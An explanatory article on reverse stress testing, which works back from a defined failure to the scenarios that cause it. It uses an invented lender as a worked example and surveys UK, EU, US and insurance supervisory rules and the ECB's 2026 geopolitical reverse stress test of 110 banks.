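# Reverse stress testing: working back from a defined failure to the scenarios that cause it

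## What is a reverse stress test?

A stress test estimates how a bank or other organisation would fare under bad conditions. In an ordinary stress test, analysts start with a scenario, such as a recession in which unemployment rises and house prices fall, and calculate the damage. In a reverse stress test, they start with a failure, such as a loss large enough to put the organisation out of business, and look for events that would cause it.

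Banks and insurers are the main users of reverse stress tests. The usual definition comes from *Stress testing* (2026), a chapter of guidance from the Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors. Under that definition, a bank takes a pre-defined adverse outcome, such as a breach of regulatory ratios, insolvency or illiquidity, and identifies possible scenarios that could lead to it. This outcome is the failure point. A scenario can be a described set of events or just a set of values for risk factors, the quantities that drive losses.

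Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, draw the ordinary test as an arrow from scenario to loss and the reverse test as an arrow from loss to scenario. The picture is correct, but it doesn't show that the reverse test has many answers. Given a model of the bank, each scenario produces one loss, but a great many scenarios, usually infinitely many, can produce the same loss. A reverse test therefore needs a rule for choosing among them, and much of the subject's difficulty lies in that rule.

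### Both directions at the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, ran one test of each kind in consecutive years.

The 2025 test was an ordinary stress test, in which 96 banks worked through the same hypothetical scenario of escalating geopolitical tensions, weaker trade and a shrinking economy, according to *Stress tests in uncertain times* (2025) by Buch, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board. Each bank had to assume that its balance sheet stayed the same for three years, which keeps the results comparable. The banks projected €628 billion of losses, and their combined CET1 ratio fell by 4 percentage points to 12.0%, according to the ECB's *Stress test shows that euro area banking sector is resilient* (2025).

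That ratio is the standard measure of a bank's strength. CET1 stands for Common Equity Tier 1, the highest-quality part of a bank's capital. It consists mostly of shareholders' money and past profits that the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The CET1 ratio is this capital divided by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky business loans much more heavily than safe government bonds.

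In 2026 the ECB ran a reverse stress test on 110 banks. It specified the outcome, a fall of at least 300 basis points (3 percentage points) in the CET1 ratio, and told each bank to construct a geopolitical scenario that would cause it. A bank that started at 15%, for example, needed a scenario that would bring it to 12% or lower. The banks' scenarios varied widely, and common triggers included wars, sanctions, broken supply chains and cyberattacks, according to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*.

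A reverse stress test can start from a failure of solvency or of liquidity. A bank is solvent while its assets are worth more than it owes, and its capital is the difference. Liquidity is its ability to find cash for payments as they fall due. A bank that holds sound thirty-year mortgages can be solvent and still run out of cash if enough depositors want their money in the same week. It may then have to sell assets quickly at low prices, and the losses reduce its capital.

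### An invented lender

Suppose a lender has 12 units of CET1 capital and 100 units of risk-weighted assets, giving it a CET1 ratio of 12%. It loses 1 unit of capital for every percentage point rise in unemployment and 2 units for every 10% fall in house prices. Its managers judge that a loss of 4 units would end the business because they expect other banks would then stop dealing with it. The lender would still be solvent, with 8 units of capital and, if its risk-weighted assets didn't change, a ratio of 8%.

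In an ordinary stress test, the managers might imagine unemployment 2 points higher and house prices 5% lower. The loss is 2 + 1 = 3 units, which the lender survives with one unit to spare. The managers still don't know whether it would survive other combinations of shocks.

Now go backwards. Write *u* for the extra percentage points of unemployment and *h* for the fall in house prices, counted in steps of 10%. The loss is *u* + 2*h*, and the lender fails whenever *u* + 2*h* ≥ 4. All the scenarios that satisfy this condition make up the failure set. A few of them appear here, with the ordinary test's scenario for comparison:

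| Extra unemployment | Fall in house prices | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5% | 3 | survives |
| 4 points | none | 4 | fails |
| none | 20% | 4 | fails |
| 2 points | 10% | 4 | fails |
| 1 point | 15% | 4 | fails |
| 3 points | 15% | 6 | fails |

On a chart with unemployment along one axis and house prices along the other, the edge of the failure set is a straight line running from a 4-point rise in unemployment to a 20% fall in house prices. Everything on the line or beyond it is a failure. (For a real bank the edge is more likely to be a curve, because shocks can make one another worse instead of simply adding up.)

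The lender fails when unemployment rises by 2 points and house prices fall by 10%. Somebody who tested the two shocks separately would probably miss this, because each causes a loss of 2 units, half of what it takes to sink the lender. Only a further 5% fall in house prices separates this scenario from the one the lender survived.

### Choosing among the failures

The managers can't prepare separately for every point beyond the line, so they have to choose among them. Picking the smallest shock that causes the failure requires a common measure, because shocks come in different units. A 4-point rise in unemployment, for example, can't be compared directly with a 20% fall in house prices. The usual measure is plausibility, which in the mathematical versions means probability.

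A probability distribution gives the likelihood of each possible value of a quantity, or of each combination of values for several quantities. The reference distribution is the one an analyst uses to judge scenarios. To continue the invented example, suppose that in any given year unemployment has a 1 in 10 chance of rising by at least 2 points and a 1 in 100 chance of rising by at least 4. House prices have the same odds of falling by at least 10% and at least 20%. If the two are independent, meaning that knowing what happened to one doesn't change the odds for the other, the chance of both milder shocks in the same year is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100. The big rise in unemployment, the big fall in house prices and the combination of milder shocks are then equally likely, so the managers still can't pick out one as the most likely.

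But unemployment and house prices are correlated, not independent, since people who have lost their jobs rarely buy houses. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Suppose house prices fall by at least 10% in half of the years in which unemployment rises by at least 2 points. The chance of both happening is then 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 20, five times the chance of either big shock on its own. The lender's loans and capital haven't changed, but under this new assumption about how the shocks are related, the managers should worry most about the two happening together.

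(Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. A bank that loses money whenever interest rates move sharply in either direction can show no correlation between rates and losses, even though the rates cause every one of the losses.)

These odds concern ranges of outcomes. Any exact pair of values has a probability of practically zero, so the mathematical versions compare probability density instead, which is roughly how much probability falls in a small patch of the chart around a point. The most likely failure scenario is the point in the failure set with the highest density. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) defines the reverse stress test as the search for this point. Since mild shocks are usually more likely than severe ones, the point tends to lie on the edge of the failure set, where the bank only just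 fails.

A bank that prepares only for the most likely failure scenario could miss a very different one that is almost as likely. Hurlin and colleagues therefore also collect the failure scenarios that are nearly as likely as the top one. Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) argue similarly in *Enhancing Financial Stability* that stress tests of whole banking sectors should use many plausible scenarios instead of one.

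Not everyone chooses the scenario by likelihood. In 2026 the ECB wanted each bank's most relevant and material scenario, even if another was more likely. Sparviero and Viola do maximise a probability, but they start from a fixed fall in one asset class and compute the most likely movements in all the others. This is a reverse stress test only in a loose sense, because it takes a separate calculation to find out whether the result would ruin anyone.

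A more basic worry is where the reference distribution comes from. Haldane (2009), in *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, compared the years before the financial crisis with British records, some going back centuries. A bank that looked in 2007 for the worst economic growth of the previous 25 years would have found −1.4%. Over the full record, the average once-in-25-years figure was −3.8%. Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, added that correlations between asset prices move towards 1 in a crisis. So a distribution fitted to calm years is likely to be wrong about the number that determined the result in the lender's case. Buch goes further and argues that nobody can sensibly assign probabilities to much of today's uncertainty.

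### From the failure point to a decision

A full exercise has four steps: fix the failure point, search for scenarios that reach it, rank or select among them, and decide what to change. *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011) offers some of the most practical advice on how to do this. It collects answers that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, gave to firms doing the exercise for the first time.

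The FSA let each firm define its own failure point and warned that a business can fail well before its capital or cash runs out. A firm may fail because the market notices its heavy exposure to a risky sector, or because trading partners refuse to deal with it on terms it can bear. It could also fail by taking so little risk that competitors drive it out of business.

The FSA told firms to start with a wide range of scenarios and narrow it down. Firms had to consider slow declines over three to five years as well as sudden shocks, such as the discovery of a large internal fraud. A scenario counted only if the firm would still fail after doing everything it currently could to save itself. Supervisors call these steps management actions, and typical ones are cutting the dividend and selling assets. If the invented lender can save 1 unit by cutting its dividend, a scenario has to cost it 5 units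 before the cut to stay in the failure set. A 2-point rise in unemployment with a 10% fall in house prices no longer costs enough.

Engineers have their own methods for working back from a loss when the subject is a machine or an organisation rather than a loan book. In a fault tree, they put the failure at the top and work down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), they also start with the losses, but look for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts.

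The FSA required firms to find their most likely routes to failure, but let them rank the scenarios without attaching a probability to any of them. That is a sensible concession because the probabilities are so unreliable. The ranking still depends on an assumption about correlation, however. Changing the correlation turned the lender's three-way tie into a clear order, and a manager who ranks by instinct is making some such assumption without writing it down.

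The firm then decides what to change, which is the purpose of the exercise. The FSA wanted firms to strengthen the business while there was still time, either by making their existing rescue steps more effective or by preparing new ones. It did not use the results to set capital requirements directly. Suppose the lender's house-price losses all come from mortgages, its unemployment losses all come from credit cards, and it sells half of the mortgages. A 20% fall in house prices now costs it 2 units, and a 2-point rise in unemployment with a 10% fall in house prices costs it 3, so neither scenario causes it to fail any more. A 4-point rise in unemployment on its own still does, because the sale did not reduce the credit card losses.

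### Why the idea took hold after 2008

Banks ran many stress tests before the financial crisis, but they tested themselves against events they could survive. According to the Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), the scenarios that banks called severe typically produced losses of no more than one quarter's earnings, and usually much less. Risk managers who wanted harsher scenarios had difficulty persuading their superiors, who often considered extreme scenarios implausible.

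Haldane describes a seminar that the Bank of England and the FSA held for banks a few years before the crisis. Officials asked which stresses the banks routinely used, and the banks described very modest ones. When the officials asked why, one banker said that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. If such a shock came, staff would lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. This is only one banker's remark, but it fits what the Basel Committee found about the size of the losses.

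By August 2008, a month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, an industry body called the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group had suggested reversing the usual stress test. CRMPG III's *Containing Systemic Risk* proposed assuming that a firm loses many billions of dollars in a short time, then working backward from its actual positions to how that could happen. The group objected that ordinary tests start from assumptions about markets, so anyone who finds those assumptions unrealistic can dismiss the result. Starting from the loss postpones that argument. The group also expected that any explanation of a very large loss would have to involve contagion between firms, which ordinary tests tended to leave out.

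A sceptical board can still dismiss the scenario that a reverse stress test produces. The Basel Committee reported that most senior managers had done much the same before the crisis, because they saw little value in studying an event with only a remote chance of happening. The committee's example is a bank with a large holding of complex credit products. Had the bank started from losses like those of the crisis and asked what could cause them, it would then have checked whether its hedges would hold when markets had seized up and the firms on the other side of the hedges were also in trouble. Some banks had bought protection from specialist insurers whose own credit then deteriorated. This argument relies on hindsight and can't show that the bank would have found the right scenario in 2006 or believed it. Supervisors still found it persuasive. In February 2009 Haldane called on banks to test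 their balance sheets "to destruction", in support of a proposal the FSA had published two months earlier. The proposal became binding on British banks in December 2010.

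## What must banks and insurers do?

The FSA made reverse stress tests compulsory in PS09/20, a policy statement published in December 2009. Firms had 12 months to prepare, as Langton reported in *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement* (2009). The rules took effect on 14 December 2010 for banks, building societies and insurers, and on 28 March 2011 for investment firms. Several firms the FSA surveyed expected to spend nothing extra on computer systems. Paul Sharma, the FSA's director of prudential policy, said the reverse test was separate from firms' other stress tests but complemented them, according to Global Custodian's *FSA Enhances Stress Testing Regime*.

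The FSA closed in 2013, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), now part of the Bank of England, took over the financial supervision of banks and insurers. Its current rule for banks dates from August 2015 and is in the *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015) chapter of the PRA's rulebook. A bank must "test its business plan to failure" by identifying a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assessing how likely they are. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high for the bank's risk appetite (the amount of risk it has decided to accept), the bank must adopt measures to prevent or reduce that risk.

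The rule doesn't define an unviable plan or specify how exact the assessment of likelihood has to be. The FSA addressed both in its 2011 answers to firms. The PRA has kept the FSA's definition of failure almost word for word in a supervisory statement, a type of document that explains how firms should meet the PRA's rules.

### When has a business failed?

*Reverse stress testing* (2015), a chapter of the PRA's supervisory statement, defines business plan failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer carry on its activities as a result. This can happen well before the firm runs out of money. The PRA's examples are a firm whose counterparties (the businesses on the other side of its trades and loans) mostly refuse to keep dealing with it, and a firm whose shareholders won't provide new capital.

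The FSA applied the same definition to insurers. When life insurers asked whether "unviable" meant insolvent, it replied that insolvency was only one way an insurer could become unviable. An insurer could also become unviable if a supervisor withdrew its authorisation or its auditors gave an adverse opinion on its accounts. Neither event necessarily ends the business, but either could start an irreversible decline.

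Loss of confidence is a realistic failure point but hard to measure, so the PRA may ask a firm how much money it would have left when it failed. The invented lender's managers would answer 8 units of capital, because they expect other banks to stop dealing with it at that level. The supervisor can challenge that figure, but it is a guess about how other banks will behave, and the lender can't check it in advance. If they would stop at 9 units, the lender would fail after losing 3 units instead of 4, and the scenario it survived in the ordinary test would make it fail.

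When firms asked where to start, the FSA let them develop a scenario from a failure's cause, its consequence or its impact, although real failures run in that order. For example, investors might notice a firm's heavy lending to a risky sector (the cause). Other firms might then refuse to deal with it (the consequence), so that it can't take on new business and its income dries up (the impact).

The lender's managers could start from the impact. They would suppose that the lender can make no new loans and ask what could cause that. One answer is that other banks cut off its funding. They would then ask why the banks might do that, and one reason might be news of heavy losses on the lender's mortgages. If the managers started from the cause instead, they would work forwards, much as in an ordinary stress test. The exercise would still count as a reverse stress test because the FSA accepted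 only scenarios that ended in failure.

### Failure in spite of a rescue

The firms thought one part of the requirement was circular, because they had to submit results that already took account of management actions and then use those results to think about management actions.

The FSA explained that the test counts only the steps a firm could take today, and that the firm then uses the result to plan better ones.

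In the lender's worst scenario so far, unemployment rises by 3 points, house prices fall by 15%, and the lender loses 6 units. Cutting the dividend saves 1 unit, but the remaining loss of 5 is still above the failure point of 4, so the lender fails. If the managers agree terms in advance with a buyer who will take some of its loans in an emergency, and this saves another 2 units, the loss falls to 3 and the lender survives. The scenario then drops out of the next test, and the managers have to find a worse one. A firm can't pass a reverse stress test the way it passes an ordinary one, because there is always some scenario that would ruin it.

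Firms can easily overestimate how well a planned rescue would work. The PRA wants rescue measures to be realistic and to account for how much time the firm would have to react. An emergency sale of loans that takes three months would not help a bank whose depositors withdraw their money in three days. If a firm's risk of failure is too high, the PRA also expects it to consider changing its business plan and to record any changes with the test results.

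A scenario that the firm survived, even narrowly, couldn't count as a reverse stress test. Firms could still submit it to show how they had narrowed down their list, and the FSA wanted to hear about any that uncovered serious problems. All firms had to submit several scenarios, and large or complex ones had to submit more. After the FSA illustrated the range of scenarios as a cube at an early meeting, some firms asked whether they had to submit eight tests, one for each extreme, and the FSA told them they didn't.

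Under the PRA's rule, a bank that belongs to a British group must test both itself and the group as a whole. The FSA let a minor subsidiary that depended on its group for survival refer to the group's test instead of running its own. For a British subsidiary that relied entirely on an overseas parent, the parent's collapse might be the obvious scenario, but the FSA also required the subsidiary to look for local ones, such as an operational failure that affected only the British business.

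The subsidiary's position shows why the word "plan" matters in the PRA's rule. A bank with sound loans and a sensible strategy can still be unable to carry out that strategy because another firm has failed. The PRA suggests that banks could consider the failure of a major counterparty, a market disruption that follows the failure of a large participant, or both together.

### Ranking in place of probabilities

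The PRA's rule requires a bank to assess how likely its failure scenarios are. The FSA had accepted a ranking for this purpose, reasoning that only scenarios that caused failure were on the list, so "most likely" meant the most likely of those.

Mathematically, managers can work out which of two scenarios is the more likely route to failure without knowing how likely failure is. For example, a large internal fraud (A) and a property crash (B) might each be enough to make the firm fail. Given that the firm has failed, the probability that A happened is P(A)/P(F), where P(F) is the probability of failure, and the probability that B happened is P(B)/P(F). Both fractions have the same denominator, so managers only need to compare P(A) with P(B).

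The other half of the duty requires a bank to act if its risk of failure exceeds its risk appetite, so the bank needs some idea of the size of P(F). A ranking of scenarios doesn't provide this. Suppose one bank has a 1 in 50 chance each year of a ruinous fraud and a 1 in 200 chance of a ruinous property crash, while for another bank the chances are 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20,000. Both banks rank fraud first, and in both it is four times as likely as the crash, but the board of the riskier bank has an urgent problem, while the board of the safer one may reasonably decide to do nothing.

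A bank that only ranks its scenarios must therefore add at least a rough estimate of likelihood, such as whether the top one could happen once in a generation or once in many centuries. A rough estimate is much simpler than a full probability model and suits numbers this unreliable. It should appear in the documents that the board approves, because the decision whether to act depends on it.

Insurers' capital requirement rests on a "1 in 200" standard, meaning that an insurer should hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Insurers asked the FSA whether the reverse stress test had to match this standard, and the FSA said there was no explicit link. The standard concerns the amount of capital, while a reverse stress test can end in a failure unrelated to capital.

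### Who signs, and does it cost capital?

Under the FSA's guidance, either the board or senior management had to sign off the test. The FSA recommended the board, which was already responsible for the firm's risks. It also expected directors to suggest events that might ruin the firm, challenge the results and approve changes to the method. The PRA now requires senior management or the governing body to review and approve the test at least once a year, and banks must update it sooner if markets or the economy change substantially. The rule means that management sees a severe test every year, which nobody had an incentive to show them before the crisis, according to the banker in Haldane's story.

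The FSA didn't set capital requirements directly from the results. But if the exercise exposed wider weaknesses in how a firm was run, or in the firm's own assessment of the capital it needed, the FSA could take them into account under Pillar 2, the part of the rules that allows extra requirements for individual firms.

There is a good argument for not tying capital requirements to reverse stress tests. A firm that expected to have to hold more capital for every alarming scenario would have a reason to submit mild ones. (The FSA itself said only that this was an internal exercise and was not intended to raise the bar.) The drawback is that supervisors have less leverage over a firm that describes how it could fail and then does nothing about it. The bank identifies the circumstances of its failure, estimates their likelihood and sets the risk appetite against which it judges the result, so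 a complacent bank could conclude at every stage that nothing needs to change.

Supervisors can challenge a firm's submission. The FSA promised to give firms feedback on poor submissions and a chance to redo them. It also planned to compare submissions, because a single firm's test can't show which events might ruin several firms at once, such as the collapse of a company that provides an outsourced service to many of them.

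### Banks outside Britain

Britain's requirement was unusually early and detailed, and firms complained that other countries had not done the same. They worried in particular about getting their boards to sign off. The FSA replied that other supervisors were adopting reverse stress tests to differing extents and that international bodies had recommended them.

The Basel Committee, one of those bodies, called on banks in its 2009 principles to work out which scenarios could threaten their viability. It replaced those principles with a shorter set in 2018. The committee cannot bind banks, so its standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them. Under its definition, a breach of regulatory ratios can serve as the failure point. A breach is easier to measure than a loss of customer confidence, but either can happen without the other.

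For banks in the European Union, the main text is the *Guidelines on stress testing* (2018) from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which works to make supervision consistent across the EU. The guidelines build on those of the EBA's predecessor and give detailed advice on how banks should design and run their stress tests. The EBA has since revised its separate guidelines on how supervisors review banks and run their own stress tests. The revised version applies from 1 January 2027, and the 2018 guidelines for banks are not among the two older sets that the EBA says it replaces.

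US guidance is much weaker. In May 2012 three federal agencies issued joint guidance for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's letter SR 12-7, *Supervisory Guidance on Stress Testing for Banking Organizations* (2012), summarises it. The letter lists reverse stress testing among the approaches that banks "should consider using", alongside scenario analysis, sensitivity analysis and enterprise-wide tests, so a bank could consider it and decide against it.

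The guidance is also separate from the stress tests that American law does require. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2012), which supervises national banks, stressed that the document sets out high-level principles and does not implement the testing rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis.

The guidance was still on both agencies' websites in 2026. In a January 2026 notice the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer and the third agency behind the guidance, classed record-keeping under the agencies' joint stress testing guidance as voluntary. It estimated that 48 banks would each spend 40 hours a year on a summary of their results. (The notice gives the year of the guidance as 2009, but its $10 billion threshold matches the 2012 document.)

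American supervisors have been cutting back guidance related to reverse stress testing. In April 2026 the agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which replaced the older advice on checking financial models cited in SR 12-7. A few weeks earlier the OCC (2026) had withdrawn its recovery planning guidelines for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Recovery plans set out how a firm would save itself in a crisis, so they are a natural place to use reverse stress test results. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, argued that prescriptive planning does little to help banks manage stress and distracts them from running a sound business.

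### Insurers

The FSA's rule covered insurers, but the PRA's current rule applies only to banks and other firms under the same capital regulation. Insurers are instead subject to a supervisory expectation, which has less legal force than a rule. Since November 2016 the PRA has expected them to include reverse stress tests in their own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), in which each insurer works out how much capital its particular risks call for. The insurer's report should define what would count as business failure and describe the events that could cause it. The Bank of England repeats this expectation in its current summary of stress testing for insurers.

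Insurers can also use reverse stress tests to check their internal models. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, a company may use its own model instead of the standard formula to calculate its 1 in 200 capital requirement. Suppose an insurer's model sets the requirement at €100 million because it gives a 1 in 200 chance of a larger loss in the coming year. The managers work back from such a loss and find that a severe storm would cause it if a major reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) failed in the same year. They put the chance of that combination at 1 in 50, which is four times the chance the model gives to all losses above €100 million.

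The managers' estimate and the model's can't both be right. The storm combined with the reinsurer's failure is only one scenario in the failure set, so it can't be more likely than the whole set. If the managers are right about the storm, a ruinous loss has at least a 1 in 50 chance, four times what the model gives. The managers may be exaggerating the danger, or the model may treat storms and reinsurers' failures as independent when a big enough storm could make a reinsurer fail. The reverse stress test can't settle which explanation is right, but it directs the discussion to one assumption that people can examine.

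Insurers will soon have less guidance in this area. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EBA's counterpart for insurance, has consulted on deleting about 83 of the 294 guidelines under Solvency II. According to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), these include some guidelines on internal models and the ORSA, and EIOPA considers them redundant or already part of normal practice. The shorter set takes effect on 30 January 2027.

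EIOPA proposed the same starting date for new guidelines that would bring reverse stress tests into recovery planning. Under a 2025 EU directive, supervisors can require an insurer to draw up a recovery plan before it gets into trouble. The insurer must test the plan against a range of severe scenarios to check that it is credible and feasible. In December 2025, EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for Guidelines to specify further the range* (2025) proposed that these scenarios should generally be broader or more severe than those in the ORSA. An insurer could reuse its reverse stress test scenarios if they met all the conditions.

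Such reuse is less simple than it sounds, because no scenario can meet both the draft's condition and the FSA's. The draft requires each scenario to threaten the insurer's viability *unless* the insurer takes remedial action in time, whereas the FSA wanted scenarios in which the firm fails even after acting. The invented lender illustrates the difference, though it isn't an insurer. It fails at a loss of 4 units and can save 1 by cutting its dividend. A loss of 4 units would therefore suit a recovery plan, since the lender survives only if it acts. A loss of 6 units would suit the FSA's test, since the lender fails even if it acts.

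A scenario can move from one group to the other. Once the managers have agreed the emergency loan sale, the lender can survive the 6-unit loss, and the scenario becomes a good test of the recovery plan. The most practical use of a reverse stress test may be to show where the present plan fails, so that managers can test a better plan against the same scenario. The PRA similarly tells banks that they may use their reverse stress tests as a starting point for recovery scenarios.

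The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, went further than EIOPA in its advice on the draft. It suggested that insurers could use a reverse stress test, rather than a standard one, as the baseline for their recovery scenarios (ESRB, 2026).

The ESRB and EIOPA disagreed about how to treat damage to an insurer's reputation. The ESRB wanted it on the list of events to consider, and ideally among the measures of a scenario's impact as well. EIOPA had preferred to leave it out of the measures because firms can assess it only in words, which would add cost and uncertainty. The ESRB conceded that it could be difficult to quantify. The summary of EIOPA's *Final Report on Guidelines on a range of macroeconomic and financial scenarios* (July 2026) lists solvency, liquidity and profitability as the measures of impact, but not reputation.

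### Where the regimes differ

All these supervisors want firms to think about their own failure, and none sets a minimum probability for the scenarios firms should consider. They differ over who decides what counts as failure. The PRA gives banks a general definition and lets each one identify its own breaking point, while the ECB's 2026 exercise set the same fall in capital for every bank. A common figure makes banks easier to compare, but a 3-percentage-point fall means something different for a bank that starts with a CET1 ratio of 20% than for one that starts with 11%. A failure point that each bank identifies for itself fits its business better.

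How a firm should treat likelihood depends on what the scenario is for. A British bank must assess it to decide whether prevention is worth the cost. Under EIOPA's draft, an insurer choosing recovery scenarios must use plausible events but may not rule one out because it seems unlikely. That makes sense for a recovery plan, because the insurer is checking whether its recovery measures would work once it is in trouble. The ESRB added that insurers should not rely on their past data to dismiss an event. Haldane's comparison of 25 years of growth figures with the full historical record supports the same point.

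Jurisdictions differ most in the consequences for the firm. A British bank must act when the risk exceeds its appetite, an EU insurer with a recovery plan must show that its remedies are credible, and an American bank does not have to run the test. American supervisors have also paid less attention to reputational risk just as the ESRB was asking for more. Cooley's *Agencies Strip Reputation Risk From Interagency Supervisory Guidance*, a law firm's briefing, reports that the Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its bank examinations in June 2025 and that the three agencies later removed references to it from 15 joint guidance documents. Under the British definition, a bank fails when the market loses confidence in it, and a damaged reputation can start that loss of confidence.

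## What happened when banks worked back from a set loss?

The ECB's 2026 exercise is unusually good evidence on the quality of reverse stress tests, because 110 banks started from the same loss and the ECB then published its criticisms of their work. Most banks built sensible scenarios but were less convincing about how their cash would hold up and how they would rescue themselves.

### Why 300 basis points?

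The ECB based the 300-basis-point figure on years in which an EU country's banking sector had lost capital. It looked back 15 to 20 years, a period that includes the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis. The median fall in those years was about 225 to 250 basis points, so a fall of 300 is somewhat worse than in a typical crisis year. Banks had to use at least 300, and about a fifth of them chose a larger figure.

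The ECB warns against comparing the target with the larger 4-point fall in the 2025 test. That test held balance sheets fixed and applied various caps and floors, which made its results more conservative. In 2026 the banks used their own models and could let their balance sheets change.

Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide support beyond what they had already approved. The ECB reasoned that a prudent bank doesn't plan on an extraordinary rescue.

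The ECB asked each bank to trace the damage through three channels. In the financial market channel, nervous investors pull back from risky assets. In the real economy channel, trade or commodity supplies break down and borrowers can't repay. The safety and security channel covers physical damage, armed conflict and cyberattacks. A single event can involve all three. A naval blockade, for example, could push up energy prices until factories default on their loans and frighten investors into selling bonds, while attackers target banks' computer systems.

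### Many stories and very different shocks

Each bank could name up to five trigger events. About a quarter named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a breakdown in trade between China and the United States, or tensions in the Taiwan Strait.

Most banks had settled on their scenarios well before fighting broke out in the Gulf in late February 2026, according to KPMG (2026). Many had traced the damage through energy prices, which KPMG calls prescient. This is weak evidence of foresight, because with 110 banks choosing up to five triggers each, some were likely to come close to the next crisis. The conflict also disrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, and few banks had the data to work out which of their borrowers would suffer. KPMG adds that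 smaller banks often can't do this kind of analysis at all. KPMG sells banks help with these exercises, so it has an interest in pointing out weaknesses, but the ECB also found that some banks' methods were "rather rudimentary".

Loan losses were a frequent cause of the fall in capital. In scenarios with falling interest rates, banks also lost much of their net interest income, the difference between the interest they earn and the interest they pay. Some banks' figures didn't match their scenarios. In some cases loan losses fell as the economy got worse, and some banks expected to keep expanding through the crisis, which would add income they might not earn.

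Cyberattacks were the operational threat that banks named most often. Of the 110 banks, 86 named them and 57 ranked them first, while 44 named disruption of services from outside suppliers. Several of the 24 banks that didn't name cyberattacks had included attacks on outside infrastructure, such as those that could cut off their borrowers' power, and counted the damage as loan losses. But operational losses did not count towards the 300 basis points, so the exercise gives no estimate of how much capital a bank would lose if it suffered a cyberattack.

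Some banks also needed far larger economic shocks than others to lose the same 300 basis points. The ECB compared the shocks with each country's history and published the spread as a colour-coded chart instead of figures. Some of the shocks may have been statistically implausible. The ECB says that needing a very large shock could mean that the bank is safe or that its model is not sensitive enough.

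A supervisor can't tell from the scenario alone whether a lender has safer loans or a model that understates losses. The invented lender loses 3 units of capital, or 300 basis points, when unemployment rises by 3 points. If its model wrongly put the loss at a quarter of a unit per point, its managers would report that unemployment had to rise by 12 points to cause the same loss. A lender with much safer loans, which really did lose only a quarter of a unit per point, would also report 12 points. To tell the two apart, the supervisor would have to examine the loans or compare the model's past predictions with actual losses.

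A reverse test is more likely to make somebody question the faulty model. In an ordinary test with a 3-point rise in unemployment, the model would produce a loss of 0.75 units, which looks reassuring. In the reverse test, it implies that unemployment would have to rise 12 points to cause the set loss, which looks absurd.

### Not much of a cash crisis

The ECB also asked what each scenario would do to the bank's liquidity. The usual measure is the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR), which divides the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash by the net cash outflow expected over 30 days of stress. The minimum is 100%. In the banks' scenarios, the median LCR fell from 186% to 163% over a year. The middle half of the banks started between 175% and 204% and ended between 150% and 185%. Liquidity was tighter in foreign currencies, where some banks' LCRs fell below 100%.

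A modest fall in liquidity can be reasonable, because a slow recession can use up capital without setting off a run, and the target concerned capital, not cash. But several banks projected no meaningful strain on their liquidity, despite a loss large enough to worry their creditors. The ECB concluded that many banks' tests don't properly capture how losses and withdrawals make each other worse.

### Rescue plans that many banks share

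The banks also had to list their management actions. Where they estimated the effects, the actions would make up for a material share of the lost capital. The ECB sorted the actions by how far they depend on conditions outside the bank, and these are some of the most common:

| Management action | Share of banks | Dependence on outside conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen IT and recovery from cyberattacks | 74% | Small |
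| Suspend dividends or cut other distributions | 59% | Some |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% | Some |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% | Some |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% | Large |
| Raise new capital | 22% | Large |

The ECB found most of these plans reasonable for one bank acting alone. But a geopolitical crisis would hit many banks at once. If 40% of them try to sell loans in the same months, prices will fall, and some of the likely buyers will also be trying to sell.

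The lender's rescue plan has this weakness. The lender survives its 6-unit loss only because the dividend cut saves 1 unit and the emergency loan sale saves 2. If the buyer is another bank in the same recession and now pays so little that the sale saves only half a unit, the net loss is 4.5 units. That is above the failure point of 4, so the lender fails.

Cutting the dividend is more dependable, because the money stays in the bank whatever other banks do. But it can't save more than the bank was going to pay out, and the ECB thought some banks had not considered how investors would react. A bank that cancels its dividend may find it harder to sell new shares a month later. Cutting lending could do wider damage. If half the banks stop taking on new business, sound companies that need to renew their loans may default, adding to every bank's losses.

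The ECB could see how far the plans overlapped because it had 110 of them to compare.

### A severe loss is not a failure

A 3-percentage-point fall in the CET1 ratio would not cause most of these banks to fail. The tested banks had a combined ratio of about 16% before the losses in the 2025 test, so it would fall to about 13%. The invented lender's ratio would fall from 12% to 9%, still above its failure point of 8%. The FSA would not have counted this as a reverse stress test. The exercise therefore shows what could badly hurt these banks, but different kinds of events may be what would make them fail.

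The results also can't show how likely such a loss is, because the ECB didn't ask for the most likely scenario. The ECB (2026) said the exercise was meant more to examine banks' ability to analyse geopolitical risk than to measure the effect on capital. Poor analysis can count against a bank in the ECB's yearly review of its governance, and so might raise its capital requirement.

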